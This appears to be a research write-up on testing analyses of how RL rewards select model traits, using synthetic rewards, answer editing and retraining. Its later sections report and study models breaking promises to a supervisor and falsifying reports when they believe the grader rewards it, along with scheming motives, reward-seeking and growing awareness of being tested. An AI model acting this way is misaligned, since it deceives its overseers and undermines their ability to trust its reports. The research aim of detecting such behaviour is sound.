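A mistake in the analysis may go unnoticed if nobody knows what the right answer is. We can catch many mistakes by training copies of a model on rewards that we designed ourselves. Let z be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the starting average. Three rewards are enough for a useful test:

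target reward = −0.1(z − 1)²
rising reward = 0.121(1 − e⁻ᶻ)
random reward = 1 or 0, decided by a coin toss

The target reward peaks at z = 1. Under the rising reward, longer answers always earn more, but each further increase in length adds less. The factor of 0.121 gives the two rewards the same gradients at the start of training. If length is normally distributed and we use the reward as fitness, a correct analysis should return the following results at the first checkpoint, apart from sampling error.

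| Result | Target reward | Rising reward | Random reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| γ | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Estimated peak | 1 | 1 | None |
| Slope below z = 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Slope above z = 1 | −0.16 | +0.02 | 0 |

The quadratic regression can't distinguish the target reward from the rising one. The only large difference between them is in the slope above the supposed peak. An analysis that reports an optimum under the rising reward isn't strict enough to use on a real reward. The target reward also exposes simpler mistakes, such as a γ of −0.10 instead of −0.20, which would mean that someone forgot to double the coefficient.

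The difference becomes clearer as training goes on. Suppose the average length has risen by one standard deviation and the spread hasn't changed. Under the target reward, β should be zero and the estimated peak should still be at 1. Under the rising reward, β should be 0.07 and the estimated peak should have moved to 2, because it stays one standard deviation above the average.

The random reward is a good control if fitness is the advantage, but not if fitness is ω, because training on random rewards can still change a model. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that random rewards raised one mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 24.6 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Other popular open models, including Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, did not benefit in this way. When random rewards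 do change a model, ω could correctly show changes in many traits unrelated to the reward.

As a control, we can shuffle the values of fitness, ω, among the rollouts on each prompt and repeat the regression. Shuffling breaks any link between fitness and the traits, so about 50 of 1,000 shuffles should give a β that is significant at the 5% level. If 200 do, the standard errors are too small.

A reward for length alone is much less noisy than a real reward. A harder test is to add the target reward to an ordinary reward for correct answers, then estimate the gradients with and without the target reward on the same rollouts. The differences should be 0.20 for β and −0.20 for γ. Correctness adds noise, so if half the answers are correct, detecting the target's curvature takes about 100 rollouts and detecting the drop above its peak takes 2,300. The bonus of 0.5 that Wang, Hao and colleagues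 added to their judges could serve as another known answer, for a slope.

### Changing the trait itself

These tests show whether the analysis measures selection correctly, but not whether a trait causes the reward or only accompanies it, because an unmeasured cause would affect a correct analysis too. To find out, we have to change the trait and keep everything else the same.

In an experiment on widowbirds, Malte Andersson altered the length of males' tails. A male with a naturally long tail may also be healthier or older, and altering the tails broke any link between tail length and these other traits. Soubki and colleagues add that males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others did, so the tail seems to have affected mating success but not the ability to hold a territory.

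For language models, the closest equivalent is to edit answers and grade them again. Suppose the regression gives hedging a gradient of 0.10 reward per standard deviation. Another model could write three versions of each of 300 answers: one with a standard deviation more hedging, one with a standard deviation less, and one with different wording but the same amount of hedging. If hedging itself earns the reward, the most hedged versions should score about 0.20 higher than the least hedged. If there is no difference, something else must have produced the gradient. The reworded versions show how much the editing alone changes the score.

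Removing hedges also shortens an answer, so we should score the edited answers on every trait in the regression and check that only hedging changed. To test for an intermediate optimum, we can write each answer at five or more lengths and see whether the middle ones score best. This also supplies the very short and very long answers that are scarce late in training, though a judge may mark down a heavily edited answer for being clumsy.

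If the reward depends only on whether a mathematics answer is correct, we can't measure the effect of checking by editing finished answers. Deleting the check leaves the final answer, and therefore the reward, unchanged. Instead, we can stop a rollout before the check, add a sentence that either starts a check or moves on, and let the model finish. With a pass rate near 50%, we need about 400 independent continuations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points.

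### Changing the reward and retraining

Regrading edited answers shows which behaviours the reward favours, but a training update may not shift the model towards those behaviours. A more complete test is to change the reward, train again from the same checkpoint and compare the results with a prediction.

In the earlier example of hedging and checking, a penalty that stops hedging from spreading should also slow the growth of checking by 36%, because the two occur together. If checking grows as fast as before, the estimates of either the gradients or the correlation between the traits must be wrong. We should make the prediction for only a few updates, since selection soon changes the correlation.

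Retraining is expensive, but one run of each kind is not enough. When Soubki and colleagues trained models with hints that were right half the time, one run in three learned to copy wrong hints. Suppose a developer changes the reward to prevent this, and none of three new runs copies the hints. If each run has a one-in-three chance of learning to copy, there is a 30% chance of getting this result even if the change had no effect. With eight runs, the chance that none would copy falls below 5%. For behaviours that some runs learn and others don't, small experiments with many seeds are more useful than a single large one.

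### Different motives can produce the same answers

Even if an analysis passes all of these checks and shows that training favours passing tests, we wouldn't know why the model tries to pass them. The reason affects what the model will do in other situations.

The behavioral selection model of December 2025 explains why. It treats a motivation as something inside an AI that favours actions it expects to lead to a particular result. Several very different motivations can produce behaviour that training reinforces equally well. A reward-seeker passes tests because it wants the reward. A *schemer* passes them so that developers will deploy it, which serves a long-term goal such as power. An AI could also have a collection of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of task, that together earn as much reward as either.

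All three would pass faulty tests as readily as sound ones. After training, the schemer might work against its developers, while the model with narrow habits might do nothing unusual. If two motivations lead to the same answers on the training prompts, they also lead to the same trait scores and rewards, so the selection gradients are identical however many rollouts we collect.

Fitness alone doesn't determine which motivation a model will have, because training starts from a model with habits learned from predicting human text, and some motivations may be simpler for a network to represent. A selection analysis gives evidence about which behaviours training reinforces, but we need another kind of experiment to learn what drives them.

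### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One such experiment puts the motivations in conflict. If a model cares about its grader's opinion, it should change its behaviour when it comes to believe that the grader wants something different. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training.

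They changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how often each used the first style:

gap = log-odds in the copy whose grader prefers it − log-odds in the other copy

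A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and tested each of these authorities against the others.

The contrast between two authorities was necessary. In early trials, each copy learned about only one authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. When the researchers put the preferences in the prompt instead, some models recognized the test and chose whatever would look best.

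The researchers also ran their own test with known answers. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training rather than the method. This is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users. But it means the method is better at detecting changes than at ranking authorities.

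#### From early to late in training

The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training progressed. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

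The most worrying result comes from a task about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. The figures measure how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
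| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

A selection analysis would have missed this change unless the training prompts included such conflicts. But the gap in log-odds describes a whole checkpoint, so we can't enter it in the regression as a trait of a rollout. The results show that o3 became more sensitive to its grader, but they come from a single run and don't show that selection for reward-seeking was the cause.

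Højmark and colleagues found some further evidence that the kind of training matters. They tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The shift increased in both, but the sizes were so different that we should not expect o3's figures to apply to other models.

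#### An attempt on Olmo 3

The first attempt to repeat the result on another model's training run failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post from 4 December, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji has published the code, the documents and all of the test outputs, so others can investigate why the attempt failed.

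Reinforcement learning did change Olmo 3. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that had the same training data but differed by about three weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version said roughly twice as often that it might be taking part in a test. A model can evidently become more suspicious of tests without becoming more eager to please its grader.

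Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to become a reward-seeker, or other habits may have earned just as much reward during its training. The failure counts against the idea that reinforcement learning makes every model a reward-seeker, but it doesn't refute the o3 result. A selection analysis of Olmo 3's public checkpoints could help explain the difference, particularly if it included tasks where pleasing the grader and doing what the user asked lead to different answers.
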